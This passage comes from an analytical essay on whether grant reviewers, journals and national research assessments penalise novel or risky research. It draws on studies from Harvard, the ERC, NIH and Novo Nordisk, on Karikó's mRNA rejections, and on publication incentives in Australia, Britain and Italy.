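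More novel proposals scored lower. According to the published estimate, the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points below the least novel, if otherwise alike. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this gap, and among the least novel ones, a little more novelty raised the score. Franzoni and Veugelers mention a similar pattern at the US National Institutes of Health, which was most likely to fund projects that built on ideas seven to ten years old.

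An earlier version of the Harvard paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), reports a smaller penalty. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points, which dropped its rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. The published estimate is equivalent to nearly 0.8 points per standard deviation, more than three times as much.

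The smaller figure is probably safer. The published one uses 689 of the ratings, those for proposals by the university's own staff, because the researchers wanted to adjust for each author's publication record. With about 14 reviewers per proposal, that is about 50 proposals, so the most novel fifth may have been only about ten. The result also depends heavily on the adjustments, without which the correlation between novelty and score was just -0.03. Some adjustment is reasonable, since proposals with more keywords tended to be both more novel and better rated, but the size of the penalty remains quite uncertain.

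Doubts about feasibility seem to explain only part of the penalty for novelty. The reviewers had also rated each proposal's feasibility, and when Boudreau and colleagues compared proposals with the same feasibility rating, the penalty shrank by only 23%. Feasibility ratings were closely related to overall scores, so the penalty should have shrunk much more if the novel proposals had seemed much less feasible. Reviewers apparently considered them only slightly less feasible than the rest but still expected less impact from them.

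That fits poorly with the argument that long shots lose because critics can attack their many unproved steps. It is as if the reviewers had lowered their estimate of direction B's potential benefit as well as its chance of success.

Rivalry doesn't seem to explain the penalty either. Reviewers scored the proposals closest to their own specialty about a point lower than those furthest from it, but they didn't penalize novelty more when the proposal was close. They also didn't disagree more about novel proposals than about others. Boudreau and colleagues think experts misunderstand ideas outside established knowledge. They can't rule out that the novel proposals were worse on average, in which case the lower scores were at least partly deserved.

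### Seeing other reviewers' scores

The Harvard reviewers decided alone, so their scores don't show what happens once reviewers start to influence one another. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested one part of that process in two competitions at a US medical school. Altogether, 369 reviewers wrote 761 reviews of 97 proposals, with more than $250,000 at stake. The first competition asked for health problems that computers could help solve and offered prizes of up to $1,000. The second offered five grants of up to $50,000 for research on the microbes that live in the human body. Most reviewers went through the same procedure:

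1. The reviewer scored a proposal's overall merit, from 1 to 8 in the first competition and from 1 to 9 in the second.
2. A screen then showed a range of scores, such as 2–5, and attributed them to other reviewers. In fact the researchers had invented them and decided at random whether to show high or low ones, as far as the reviewer's own score allowed.
3. The reviewer could change the original score.
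4. In the second competition, the reviewer also had to explain the decision.

Lane and colleagues expected low scores to have more influence than high ones. The table gives the average change in a reviewer's score, relative to the change among reviewers who saw scores similar to their own.

| Reviews compared | After seeing lower scores | After seeing higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | -0.76 | +0.45 |
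| Reviews with a middling first score | -0.63 | +0.56 |
| Middling first scores, comparing each reviewer's own decisions | -0.91 | +0.51 |

Across all reviews, seeing low scores instead of high ones made a difference of 1.2 points, nearly a quarter of the average first score of 5.1. A few reviewers saw only their own scores again, and none changed anything.

The difference between the two reactions is less certain. Reviewers who gave a proposal the top or bottom score could see scores that differed from their own in only one direction, so it is fairer to compare reviewers who started in the middle. Among them, the gap shrinks to 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. It widens again in the last row, which uses only 305 reviews from people who judged more than one proposal.

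Reviewers also discussed a proposal's merits more often in their comments after seeing scores lower than their own (85% of comments) than after seeing higher scores (74%) or similar ones (62%). One reviewer gave a proposal a 5, saw scores of 1–3 and cut the score to 3. The reviewer complained that the applicants hadn't explained how they would deal with a confounding factor, and predicted that the clinical impact "would be minimal". Another reviewer gave a 2, saw scores of 4–6 and kept the original score, writing, "My score is not influenced by other reviewers' evaluation."

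A low score was apparently enough to make the first reviewer look for a flaw, even though nobody had shown them one. Some reviewers may instead have lowered their scores first and looked for reasons afterward, because the form asked for an explanation.

To see how this might affect awards, Lane and colleagues looked at 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match the real reviewers' average. Reviewers lowered their scores in 40 cases, raised them in 14 and left them unchanged in 106. Of the proposals that would have won on their first scores, four out of ten in the first competition and two out of five in the second lost their places.

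The study didn't measure risk, so it is harder to tell whether the losing proposals were long shots. Lane and colleagues reason that a panel that focuses on weaknesses will prefer a proposal with few weaknesses to one with great strengths and obvious faults. Suppose two reviewers both give the benchmark team a 5, while one gives the theory team a 3 and the other a 7. If each then sees the other's scores and reacts like the average reviewer in the first row of the table, the theory team's 7 falls by 0.76 and its 3 rises by 0.45. Its average drops from 5 to about 4.85, so the benchmark team wins.

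Exchanging scores therefore hurts proposals that divide reviewers, and some scientists would like funders to favor such proposals. But the novel proposals at Harvard didn't divide reviewers more than the others did. If that is generally true, exchanging scores would hurt novel proposals no more than conventional ones. Real panels also exchange reasons, which gives a proposal's supporters a chance to answer its critics.

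### When the panel meets

A study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder, comes closer to testing the effect of discussion. Reviewers there first score proposals alone, and a panel then meets to recommend winners. Feliciani, Christensen, Walsh and Franzoni examined ten years of these decisions, and Franzoni and Veugelers summarize the results. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel meetings, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score and budget in the same competition.

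The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals overall, so out of 100 novel proposals it would have funded 19 or 20 instead of 21. This small penalty fits the case against judging by argument better than the Harvard result does, because it appeared only after the panel had talked. But the meeting may not have caused the penalty. Panel members might have noticed real problems that the scores didn't reflect, or wanted to spread the money across different fields.

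### Funders that ask for risky research

A funder can tell its panels to take more risks, as the European Research Council (ERC) has done since the European Union set it up in 2007. The ERC also offered five-year grants averaging about €2 million, to give scientists time to recover from early setbacks. According to *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), the ERC received about 43,000 applications in its first seven years and funded about 4,400.

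The published version of that study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), looked at the papers applicants had written before applying. Applicants with highly novel papers were less likely to win a grant than those without, even among scientists with an excellent publication record. The penalty was larger for scientists early in their careers and for those outside top institutions. Franzoni and Veugelers add that early-career applicants at top institutions faced no such penalty.

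The grants also did little to make the winners' research more novel. Among established scientists, winning had no significant effect. Early-career winners did produce more novel work than early-career applicants who lost, but this was partly because the losers cut back on it. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that novelty isn't rewarded. *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?* (Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz, 2025) studied applicants from 2014 to 2020 and found no significant increase in the novelty of winners' work compared with that of equally excellent applicants who lost.

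Some of the ERC's penalty may come from applicants' citation figures rather than from the arguments in their proposals. Science|Business reports that, according to Veugelers and colleagues, overloaded panels took shortcuts such as searching online for these figures. Novel papers take longer to become highly cited and tend to appear in less-cited journals. A scientist with a novel record could therefore look weak on these figures before anyone discussed the proposal.

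*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) found a penalty for novel applicants in a Swiss program that funds teams proposing breakthrough research. The study covered 255 applications from 2008 to 2012. Lead applicants counted as novel if, in the previous three years, they had published a paper citing two journals that had not been cited together before, and if at least 20 later papers cited the same pair. The 20-paper minimum was meant to exclude combinations that were new but useless.

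Applications with a novel leader scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale and had a 31% lower chance of funding, after adjustments for the applicants' records and the type of project. Without adjustments, about 29% of these applications were funded, compared with 47% of the rest. Only about 35 applications had novel leaders, so both estimates are rough. Novel scientists were still about 15% more likely to apply than other Swiss scientists.

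Some novel teams also did well. In the average application with the top grade, 22% of the team were novel scientists, nearly the same as the 24% in applications with the bottom grade. For grades 3 to 5, the figure was between 11% and 13%. This is roughly what we would expect if novel teams proposed riskier research and reviewers could sometimes recognize their good proposals, though only 22 applications received the top grade.

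The ERC and Swiss studies both measured the novelty of applicants' past papers, not of their proposals. A scientist with a record of novel work can propose routine work, and the panels in both programs knew who was applying. The results are therefore better evidence of how panels treat scientists with novel records than of how they treat novel proposals.

Evidence from Japan suggests that the link between competitive funding and novelty depends heavily on the scientist's status. Wang, Lee and Walsh compared research funded by competitive grants with research funded by money that institutions distribute internally. As Ke and colleagues report, the competitively funded research was more novel on average, contrary to what critics of grant review would expect. But this was true only for high-status scientists, and among low-status scientists the competitively funded research was less novel.

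This resembles the ERC's leniency toward young scientists at top institutions. Reviewers who can't judge a novel idea may rely on the reputation of the person proposing it. If so, an unknown theory team would do worse than a famous one with the same plan. But reviewers in the Harvard experiment couldn't see applicants' names and still marked down novel proposals, so reputation can't be the whole explanation.

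### Novelty in finished papers

Journals seem more welcoming to novel work. Teplitskiy (one of Lane's co-authors) and other colleagues found in 2022 that journals accept novel papers more often than conventional ones. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers tend to appear in less-cited journals, but both findings could be true if researchers are more likely to submit novel papers to those journals.

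Journal reviewers have an advantage over grant reviewers because the work is already done. Lane and colleagues point out that the strengths of a finished paper are largely known, so a reviewer can reasonably concentrate on its weaknesses. A proposal's strengths and weaknesses are not yet fully known, so a reviewer who concentrates on the weaknesses will give too little weight to what the research might achieve. Experts may therefore be wary of novelty only when they have to take its benefits on trust. If so, the theory team would gain little by making its plan more conventional, but might gain a lot from one early theorem that reviewers could check.

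## How much valuable research do evaluators reject?

Critics of cautious funders often tell stories of scientists who won a Nobel Prize after years of rejection. Many of these stories are true, but to use them as evidence, we need to know why evaluators rejected these scientists' proposals and how many of the other proposals they rejected would have failed.

### Katalin Karikó's grant applications

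Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins. In 1984 two Harvard scientists found a way to make working mRNA in a test tube, and by 1990 another group had injected it into animals, whose cells then made the protein it coded for. In principle, doctors could use mRNA to make a patient's body produce its own medicine. The Hungarian biochemist Katalin Karikó worked on this idea after joining the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in 1989.

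Katalin Karikó submitted more than 20 grant applications, first for small sums and then for larger ones from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers (2021) in *Funding Risky Research*. She was repeatedly turned down. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania moved her off the faculty because her bosses felt her work was unproductive, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel* (2023).

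The doubters had some evidence. The Nobel Assembly (2023) notes that scientists considered laboratory-made mRNA unstable and hard to deliver, and that it caused inflammation. Karikó's later collaborator, the immunologist Drew Weissman, recalls in Lederman and Greenspan's *Interview with Drew Weissman* (2024) that companies had tried mRNA in cancer vaccines and given up after finding that it didn't work.

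Every year, Karikó made the case for her research direction to her department chair, who listened for a few minutes and then criticized her for bringing in too little grant money per square foot of laboratory space, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó* (2023). This looks more like a problem with incentives than with argument, since a better argument wouldn't have changed that figure. She was also stuck because she needed money to get the results that would win her money.

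Franzoni and colleagues obtained the reviews of two later applications to NIH. In 2007 reviewers placed one in the lower half, so the panel never discussed it. Two of the three called the work novel, while the third complained of a "relative lack of novelty". The reviewers wanted more preliminary data and thought some of the experiments would probably fail. In 2012 reviewers of an application by Karikó and Weissman also objected that the preliminary data were insufficient. Both reviews came after the two scientists had published their prize-winning discovery in 2005.

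However, both applications were about stroke treatments, and the success of mRNA vaccines doesn't show that those would have worked. The earlier rejections are also hard to judge. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have been too afraid of risk, or may have noticed that Karikó hadn't yet solved the problem of inflammation. Nobody can know whether more money would have helped her solve it sooner, perhaps in time for a vaccine against the 2009 swine flu.

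### A prize-winning paper that three journals refused

Karikó and Weissman solved the inflammation problem by asking why immune cells react to laboratory-made mRNA but not to the body's own. Natural RNA has many chemically altered bases (the "letters" of the genetic code), and the laboratory version had none. When they altered the bases in their mRNA, the inflammation almost disappeared.

An early, checkable result like this ought to help a speculative direction, but the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* all underestimated its worth and returned the paper without sending it to reviewers. In Weissman and Karikó's interview *Persistent progress* (2021), Karikó remembers the phrase "incremental improvement", which she had to look up in a dictionary.

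The journal *Immunity* did send the paper out for review. One reviewer liked it, two hated it and one was undecided. The authors kept revising it and told the editors that the hostile reviewers had missed the point. The reviewer who liked it later told the authors he had fought for it. *Immunity* accepted the paper after this long debate, whereas the three refusals came from editors who had heard none. Although it is only one paper, this is some evidence against the view that argument causes such mistakes.

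*Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) discusses 24 future laureates who met resistance from journal editors or referees, and 19 who met it from the scientific community. Rosalyn Yalow's case is probably the best known. In 1955 the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* turned down a paper in which she and Solomon Berson reported that patients treated with insulin develop antibodies to it. The referees had the data but didn't accept the interpretation that the protein binding the insulin was an antibody. The journal published the paper after Yalow and Berson removed "insulin antibody" from the title.

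Campanario and Acedo also surveyed 815 authors of highly cited articles, and PLOS quotes the results. Of the 132 who replied, 85 (64%) reported trouble with referees, editors or other scientists. The referees' most common objections were that the findings were too small an advance, lacked practical impact, or rested on a wrong hypothesis or concept. Scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. If none of those who didn't reply had any trouble, the share would be about 10%.

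These objections were to finished papers, so it isn't surprising that a lack of early results doesn't top the list. But they suggest that producing evidence only partly protects a research direction, because evaluators can still misjudge how valuable it could be.

### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks can't do certain tasks that look easy, such as telling whether a drawing is all in one piece. The proofs were correct, but Minsky and Papert also suspected that adding layers wouldn't help much. They were wrong about that, and in the 1980s researchers popularized a practical way to train networks with several layers.

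For years afterward, rival methods often did as well or better on the small datasets and slow computers of the time. A reviewer who wanted good short-term results had a fair reason to prefer those methods.

In 2012, reviewers for CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, gave low scores to a paper from Yann LeCun's group. LeCun withdrew it and protested in a letter to the organizers that its system beat all published results on three standard datasets. He also said the reviewers had penalized the system for learning which features of an image to use instead of relying on features designed by people. Later that year AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, a more famous benchmark than the ones LeCun had cited, and most of the field soon accepted learned features.

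### What happened to 1,008 medical manuscripts

We can't tell from stories like these how often evaluators miss good work. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) tried to find out by following 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals published 62 of them. Another 757 appeared elsewhere, and the remaining 189 either disappeared or changed too much to be recognized.

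The journals generally chose well, in that papers reviewers rated more highly tended to receive more citations later. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers. Bloom (2014) explains in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that Siler and colleagues took this to mean that scientific gatekeepers have a problem with exceptional or unconventional work.

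These numbers are less surprising than they sound. If the journals had picked their 62 papers by lottery from the 819 that were eventually published, they would have missed all 14 future successes about a third of the time. Editors rejected about 77% of all the manuscripts without review at least once. At that rate, we would expect 10 or 11 of any 14 to be rejected this way, which is close to the actual 12, so editors did not single out the future successes for quick rejection.

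Still, leading editors should choose better than a lottery would, and the papers they chose had the advantage of appearing in a famous journal. The editors seem fairly good at telling ordinary papers from weak ones but poor at spotting those that will be cited most. Predicting citations may not have been their aim, though. Bloom, an editor at *The BMJ*, one of the three journals, says its research editors select papers for their effects on clinical practice and breadth of interest, not for future citations.

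Other studies also suggest that most rejected papers have less impact. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts received 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Comparing papers within the same journal partly accounts for the lower visibility of less famous journals.

*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* studied one social simulation journal. The articles it published averaged 34.4 citations, while the manuscripts it rejected averaged 13.7 if another journal published them. But the citation counts of those rejected manuscripts had a standard deviation of 28.5, more than twice their average, so at least a few were highly cited. All of these studies concern finished papers, which are easier to judge than proposals.

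### Papers that nobody noticed for decades

Citations also take time, sometimes far more than any evaluator would wait. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied 22 million papers to see how often recognition comes late. They calculated a score for each paper:

1. Draw a straight line on a graph from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year.
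2. For each year in between, measure how far the paper fell below the line.
3. Divide that gap by the year's citations, or by 1 if there were none.
4. Add up the results.

A paper whose citations grow steadily scores 0. One that goes uncited for ten years and then receives ten citations in a year scores 45. One that goes uncited for 50 years and then receives 100 citations in a year scores 2,450, which would place it in the top 15.

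The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption whose citations took off in 2002. Citations of a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson also took off that year. The list includes a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. Its citations took off in 1994, so a famous author does not guarantee early citations.

Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional, meaning that there is no clear gap between these papers and normal ones. Long delays followed by great success are still rare. A score of about 33 put a paper in the top 1%, so even the modest example with a score of 45 would have been included.

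Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields, which a panel of specialists could hardly have predicted. But journals had published all of these papers, so the study measures how slowly scientists recognize some work, not how often evaluators reject it. It also misses papers that scientists have yet to recognize.

### The missing denominator

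Suppose funders reject 1,000 long shots, of which 10 would have succeeded. Critics could collect ten embarrassing stories, although 99% of the rejected projects would have failed. Such stories leave out the total number of long shots that funders rejected, which is needed to calculate the share that would have succeeded.

Yet a funder can be right that a project will probably fail and wrong to reject it. If each project costs one unit, funding all 1,000 costs 1,000 units and produces 10 successes. That pays if a success is worth more than 100 units on average. The same ten stories could come from a much smaller or larger pile of rejections:

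| Long shots rejected | Share that would have failed | Value per success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 units |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100 units |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 units |

The required value also depends on what else the money could fund. If ordinary projects return 1.5 units for every unit spent, a success in the middle row must be worth more than 150 units. But funders don't have to fund the whole pile. If reviewers could pick out a tenth of it that contained half the successes, they would be funding 100 projects with 5 successes, and each success would need to be worth only 20 units to break even.

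Penn alone has collected more than $1 billion in royalties from the mRNA patents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A small company that Karikó and Weissman founded in 2006 received about $1 million from a government grant program. The royalties would cover roughly 1,000 grants of that size. But mRNA is one of the most valuable successes in modern medicine, and it owed much of its value to a pandemic, so funders who treat its value as typical of a success will fund far too much research.

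Even the count of valuable projects that evaluators rejected is incomplete, because the famous cases are those that survived rejection. Karikó met Weissman by chance at a photocopier, and he supported some of the early mRNA work with an NIH grant for an unrelated project. Franzoni and colleagues note that without that meeting Karikó might have given up, and nobody would now count her rejections as mistakes.

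Most rejections are never clearly shown to be right or wrong. In the spring of 2020, Weissman's group asked NIH to fund a vaccine against many coronaviruses at once, and a reviewer replied that it wasn't needed. New variants of the COVID-19 virus soon made such a vaccine look necessary. But it might still not work, and by 2024 the group's candidate was only just entering its first human trials.

The calculation should also include research that was funded and failed. The German company CureVac began working on mRNA around 2000, before the companies that later succeeded with it. In June 2020, before any regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine, the German government agreed to invest €300 million in CureVac. Its COVID-19 vaccine, which used unmodified bases, was less than 50% effective in its final trial, compared with about 95% for the two that used modified bases. The company blamed new variants,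 while Weissman, who helped invent the modification, tells Lederman and Greenspan that the vaccine produced too few antibodies. CureVac had persisted for about twenty years, just as Karikó had, so a funder can't use persistence to choose which unlikely project to support.

Studies of published papers have a similar gap, because they leave out projects that never led to a paper. Franzoni and colleagues cite research by Foster and others, who found that papers on previously unexplored chemical relationships received 52% more citations on average than papers that repeated known ones. If unpublished projects count as zero citations, exploring new relationships earns more citations on average only when its chance of producing a paper is more than about two-thirds that of repeating known ones.

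Weissman himself sometimes tells students that their projects won't work and that they should move on. They ask why they should stop when he spent 20 years on RNA. He answers, in *Persistent progress*, that he and Karikó kept getting good results. So even this long shot had near-term evidence, though for years that evidence convinced few people outside their laboratory.

The famous cases prove that evaluators sometimes reject extremely valuable work, and the surviving reviews show some of their reasons. But a funder can't decide whether to accept more long shots from such cases, however many there are. It would need to know how rejected projects turn out when someone funds them. It could find out by funding a random sample of its rejected proposals and waiting for the results, but the sample would have to be large. If 1% of long shots succeed, a funder that backed 100 would have a 37% chance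 of seeing no successes, and might wrongly conclude that its reviewers had missed nothing.

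## What national research assessments do to research

A funder that can't tell which proposals will succeed could instead reward research that has already succeeded. Many governments do something like this when they divide money among universities. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre distinguishes countries that put publication metrics into a formula from countries that ask experts to judge the publications, sometimes with the help of metrics. If metrics distort research and expert judgment doesn't, the two kinds of system should have different effects.

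### How publications become money

Britain has assessed its universities' research every few years since 1986 (Adams et al., 2020). The Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) last ran in 2008, and the Research Excellence Framework (REF) replaced it in 2014. Universities submit papers and books, and panels of experts read them, discuss them and award up to four stars. The results help decide how to distribute about £2 billion a year, according to REF 2029 (2026), the team running the next exercise. After the 2021 round, England's funding formula gave four-star research four times the weight of three-star research and gave lower grades nothing. Universities can spend this money as they see fit, whereas a project grant must be spent on the project (Arnold, Simmonds and colleagues, 2018).

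Australia counted publications instead. Its universities began reporting them to the government in 1993, and from 1995 the totals helped determine their research funding. The bibliometrician Linda Butler reports in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (2004) that an article in a refereed journal was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002. A book eventually counted as five articles. An article in *Nature* earned as much as one in an obscure journal. The formula was a fairly pure case of the McNamara fallacy, since it was meant to reward quality but didn't measure it.

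Italy's national assessment, the VQR, began in 2011 and mixes the two approaches. Algorithms that use citation data have graded most journal articles, and reviewers have read the books. The third round covered 65,000 researchers and guided up to 30% of universities' basic budgets, according to Research Professional News' *Study suggests advent of assessment drove “anomalous” national citation patterns*.

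The same reform changed how Italian scientists become professors. A candidate must first pass two of three thresholds, for articles, citations and the h-index (the largest number h for which she has h papers with at least h citations each). Citations from her own papers count toward the thresholds, which were initially set at the medians for people who already held the job.

### Australia's extra papers

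Butler reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) that Australia's share of the papers in a major citation index had grown by 25% in a decade. Over roughly the same period, Australia had fallen from sixth to tenth among 11 countries in citation impact. Her 2004 chapter sorted journals into quarters by how many citations their papers received, and tracked Australian universities' share of the papers in each quarter.

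| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most-cited quarter | -2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | -8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least-cited quarter | -4% | +100% |

Butler checked several other explanations. New universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers rose no faster than before. Australian hospitals, government agencies and the national research organization CSIRO, which the formula did not cover, showed no similar change around 1990. The jump appeared in every field of university research, and in nearly all of them the least-cited journals gained most.

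Her best evidence is the comparison with hospitals and CSIRO, because a change that affected all of Australian science should have shown up there too. The comparison can't rule out other changes within universities, which the government had reorganized in 1988.

Fourteen years later, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with data from a longer period and concluded that Butler was wrong. They found that Australia's output and its average impact had both risen. They wrote that if paying for output affected quality at all, the effect was "positive and not negative".

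In *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*, Purnell (2019) summarizes Butler's reply to her critics. They thought she had looked too soon after the policy changed, but she said universities knew what was coming and had responded before the rules took effect. She also objected to treating a paper in a low-impact journal as a low-quality paper, and pointed out that Australian output in high-impact journals had grown too, though more slowly.

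Part of the disagreement may be about whether to judge by total citations or by the average per paper. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in each quarter of the journals, and each paper earns 8 citations in the top quarter, 4 in the second, 2 in the third and 1 in the bottom. If its output grows at the rates in the table's last column, its total citations rise from 1,500 to 1,994 but the average falls from 3.75 to 3.33, so the two sides could reach opposite verdicts from the same figures. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, tried to reconcile the two sides and thought the critics had somewhat overstated what Butler claimed.

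Whether quality appears to rise or fall with output also depends on how quality is measured. Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, studied Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Higher output was associated with more citations per paper than is normal for the field, as van den Besselaar and colleagues would expect, but also with a smaller share of papers in top-quarter journals, as Butler would expect.

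But the critics did claim that Australia's average had risen, so arithmetic alone doesn't settle the dispute. Butler's national ranking looks like the weaker part of her case. Australia had already fallen to tenth by 1993, the year universities started reporting publications and two years before the counts affected their funding. Universities may have anticipated the policy, but it is hard to believe they did so early enough to explain the whole fall. Her finding about where the extra papers were published fits the dates better.

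Neither side measured which research directions Australians chose. A low-impact journal might publish a hasty fragment of a larger study or careful, slow, specialized work. The formula gave academics a reason to split one long project into several quick papers, but a shift between journals doesn't show how many did.

The count also proved hard to remove. In 1999 the government proposed dropping it because it had probably increased volume "at the expense of quality". The vice-chancellors' committee objected, and the government kept it. More than half of the universities were getting a larger share of their money from publications than the formula's nominal 10%, so they stood to lose money if the count was dropped.

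### What British researchers publish before a deadline

UK researchers still seem to rush out papers before assessment deadlines, even though the panels read the work and so shouldn't reward quick, weak papers. *Short-term incentives of research evaluations* (Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers around the assessments of 1996, 2001, 2008 and 2014. Papers from just before a deadline received fewer citations and appeared in lower-impact journals than papers from just after it, and the pattern reversed abruptly once the deadline passed.

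The effects are modest. *The REF is ruining UK research* (Groen-Xu and Coveney, 2023) reports that researchers published 4% more journal papers before deadlines than in the years after them, and that these papers received 5% fewer citations over the next five years. A department averaging 100 papers a year would publish about 102 before the deadline and 98 after it. The increases were much larger among the work that universities submitted, with 29% more papers and 60% more books in the submission year.

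An early version of the study relied mainly on submitted work. Steven Hill, then head of research policy at England's funding council, objected that researchers choose what to submit and can see which of their older papers have done well. The older papers in a submission would therefore look better than the recent ones, even if nobody had rushed. Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues replied that the recent papers were also in lower-impact journals, and that researchers know a journal's standing from the start.

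The later study answers Hill more fully because its main data include papers that universities never submitted, so selection can't explain the dip in citations of all British papers. Selection may well explain much of the difference between the 4% and the 29%. Hill's other objection, that citations and journal rankings are not what the panels mean by quality, still stands, and nobody has shown that the panels thought the late papers worse.

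Researchers can rush to meet a deadline without changing direction. A historian who finishes her book in December instead of June may have skipped some polishing while keeping the same subject. Three other findings are more relevant to research horizons. Papers published before a deadline appeared in journals whose articles stop attracting citations sooner, which suggests topics that date faster. Papers published after a deadline varied more in quality. Riskier projects would produce that difference, but so would a burst of routine papers before the deadline. The earlier version also found the largest swings in slow fields such as history.

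Groen-Xu and Coveney add that academics at leading universities were discouraged from entering new areas because results "would take too long for the next REF". If the assessments were seven years apart, the theory team would have to start its five-year project within the first two years to finish before the next one. A team that started later would have nothing to submit to that assessment, however highly a panel might eventually rate its theory.

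The pressure therefore comes more from the timing of assessments than from how the panels reach their verdicts. Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows* reports that researchers published more steadily in years they spent abroad, which also suggests that the timing of British assessments matters. Money doesn't seem to be the main cause, since the swings in publishing were larger in departments that depended less on REF funding. According to the consultancy Technopolis Group, many national systems change behavior a lot even though they redistribute little money, perhaps because researchers care more about esteem and career prospects than about their university's income.

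Expert panels have also affected the form of the work they receive. Purnell describes a 2017 study by Marques and others, which found that journal articles rose from 57% of submissions in 2001 to 77% in 2014. Universities apparently submitted the types of publication they expected to score well, although no rule required the panels to prefer articles to books.

These findings don't show that British research got worse overall. *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater*, a 2015 critique of the assessments, concedes that the citation impact of British research rose past that of the United States, Germany and France, though almost entirely because of the natural sciences. We can't observe how British research would have done without the assessments. Groen-Xu and Teixeira's team themselves thought that research might be less productive without any assessment.

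### Italian scientists cite Italian scientists

Italy gives the clearest example of people responding to a number. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, wanted to detect scientists who cite themselves or trade citations with friends. Such trades are almost impossible to spot one by one, so they looked for the effect on the whole country. They defined a country's inwardness as

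inwardness = 100 × (citations from papers with an author in that country) / (all citations to the country's papers).

Italy's inwardness was 20.6% in 2000, the sixth highest of 11 rich countries. It rose by 1.8 points by 2008, much like the others. From 2008 to 2016 it rose by another 8.3 points, compared with an average of about 3.5 in the other ten countries, and Italy ended second to the United States. Italy had the largest increase of the 11 countries in 23 of 27 fields. If gaming caused all of Italy's extra increase, it would account for about one in twenty citations to Italian papers.

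Joint papers with foreign researchers can raise a country's inwardness even when no one is gaming citations, but Italy had less international collaboration than almost any other European country in the group, and its collaboration did not increase unusually. Italy's inwardness also began to rise slightly before the 2011 reform. Baccini and colleagues explain that a scientist who starts citing herself in 2012 cites papers from 2009 and 2010, which raises the figures for those years.

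Another innocent explanation is that Italian scientists narrowed their interests and so had fewer foreign colleagues to cite. Baccini and colleagues find this implausible, because it would have had to happen suddenly, in most fields and only in Italy, but they have no direct evidence against it. This explanation would matter more for research directions than theirs does, because scientists can add needless references to their own papers without changing what they study.

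The country-wide figures can't separate the effects of the VQR from those of the career thresholds, because the two arrived at nearly the same time. The thresholds are probably the main cause, since a few more citations could decide whether a scientist is promoted but would hardly change her university's budget. An earlier study by Seeber and others, which Baccini and colleagues cite, found that self-citation rose significantly after 2010 among scientists who still needed to meet the thresholds.

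### Reading papers and counting them

The studies of the three systems measured different things, so we can't rank the systems by how much they distort research. There is no common scale for comparing a 4% increase in British papers with an 8-point rise in Italian inwardness, for example. But we can still compare the incentives each system created.

Under the Australian count, a weak paper earned as much as a brilliant one, so the easiest response was to write more weak papers. British panels removed that incentive by grading quality, but a formula can remove it too. Since 1989 Spain has paid bonuses to researchers for articles in journals from roughly the top third of their field, and output in indexed journals rose as the government intended. Norway counted publications but paid more for those in a higher tier of journals. *Science of science* (2022) cites a comparison by Schneider, Aagaard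 and Bloch that found no drift toward low-impact journals in Norway like the one in Australia.

Van den Besselaar and Sandström dispute that comparison too, arguing in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* that its own evidence contradicts its conclusion that Norway's model worked better. If Schneider and colleagues are right, though, the Australian problem came from ignoring quality, and a government could fix it without having reviewers read the papers.

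Reading has an advantage when the work is unusual, because a panel can recognize an important theory in a minor journal that Spain's and Norway's formulas would miss. But even a panel that never makes a mistake can give departments a reason to avoid risky research, because work can't score above the top grade, however important it is. Suppose a department can pursue direction A, with a 90% chance of three-star work, or direction B, with a 5% chance of four-star work and otherwise nothing. England gives three-star work a weight of 1 and four-star work a weight of 4, so A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.2.

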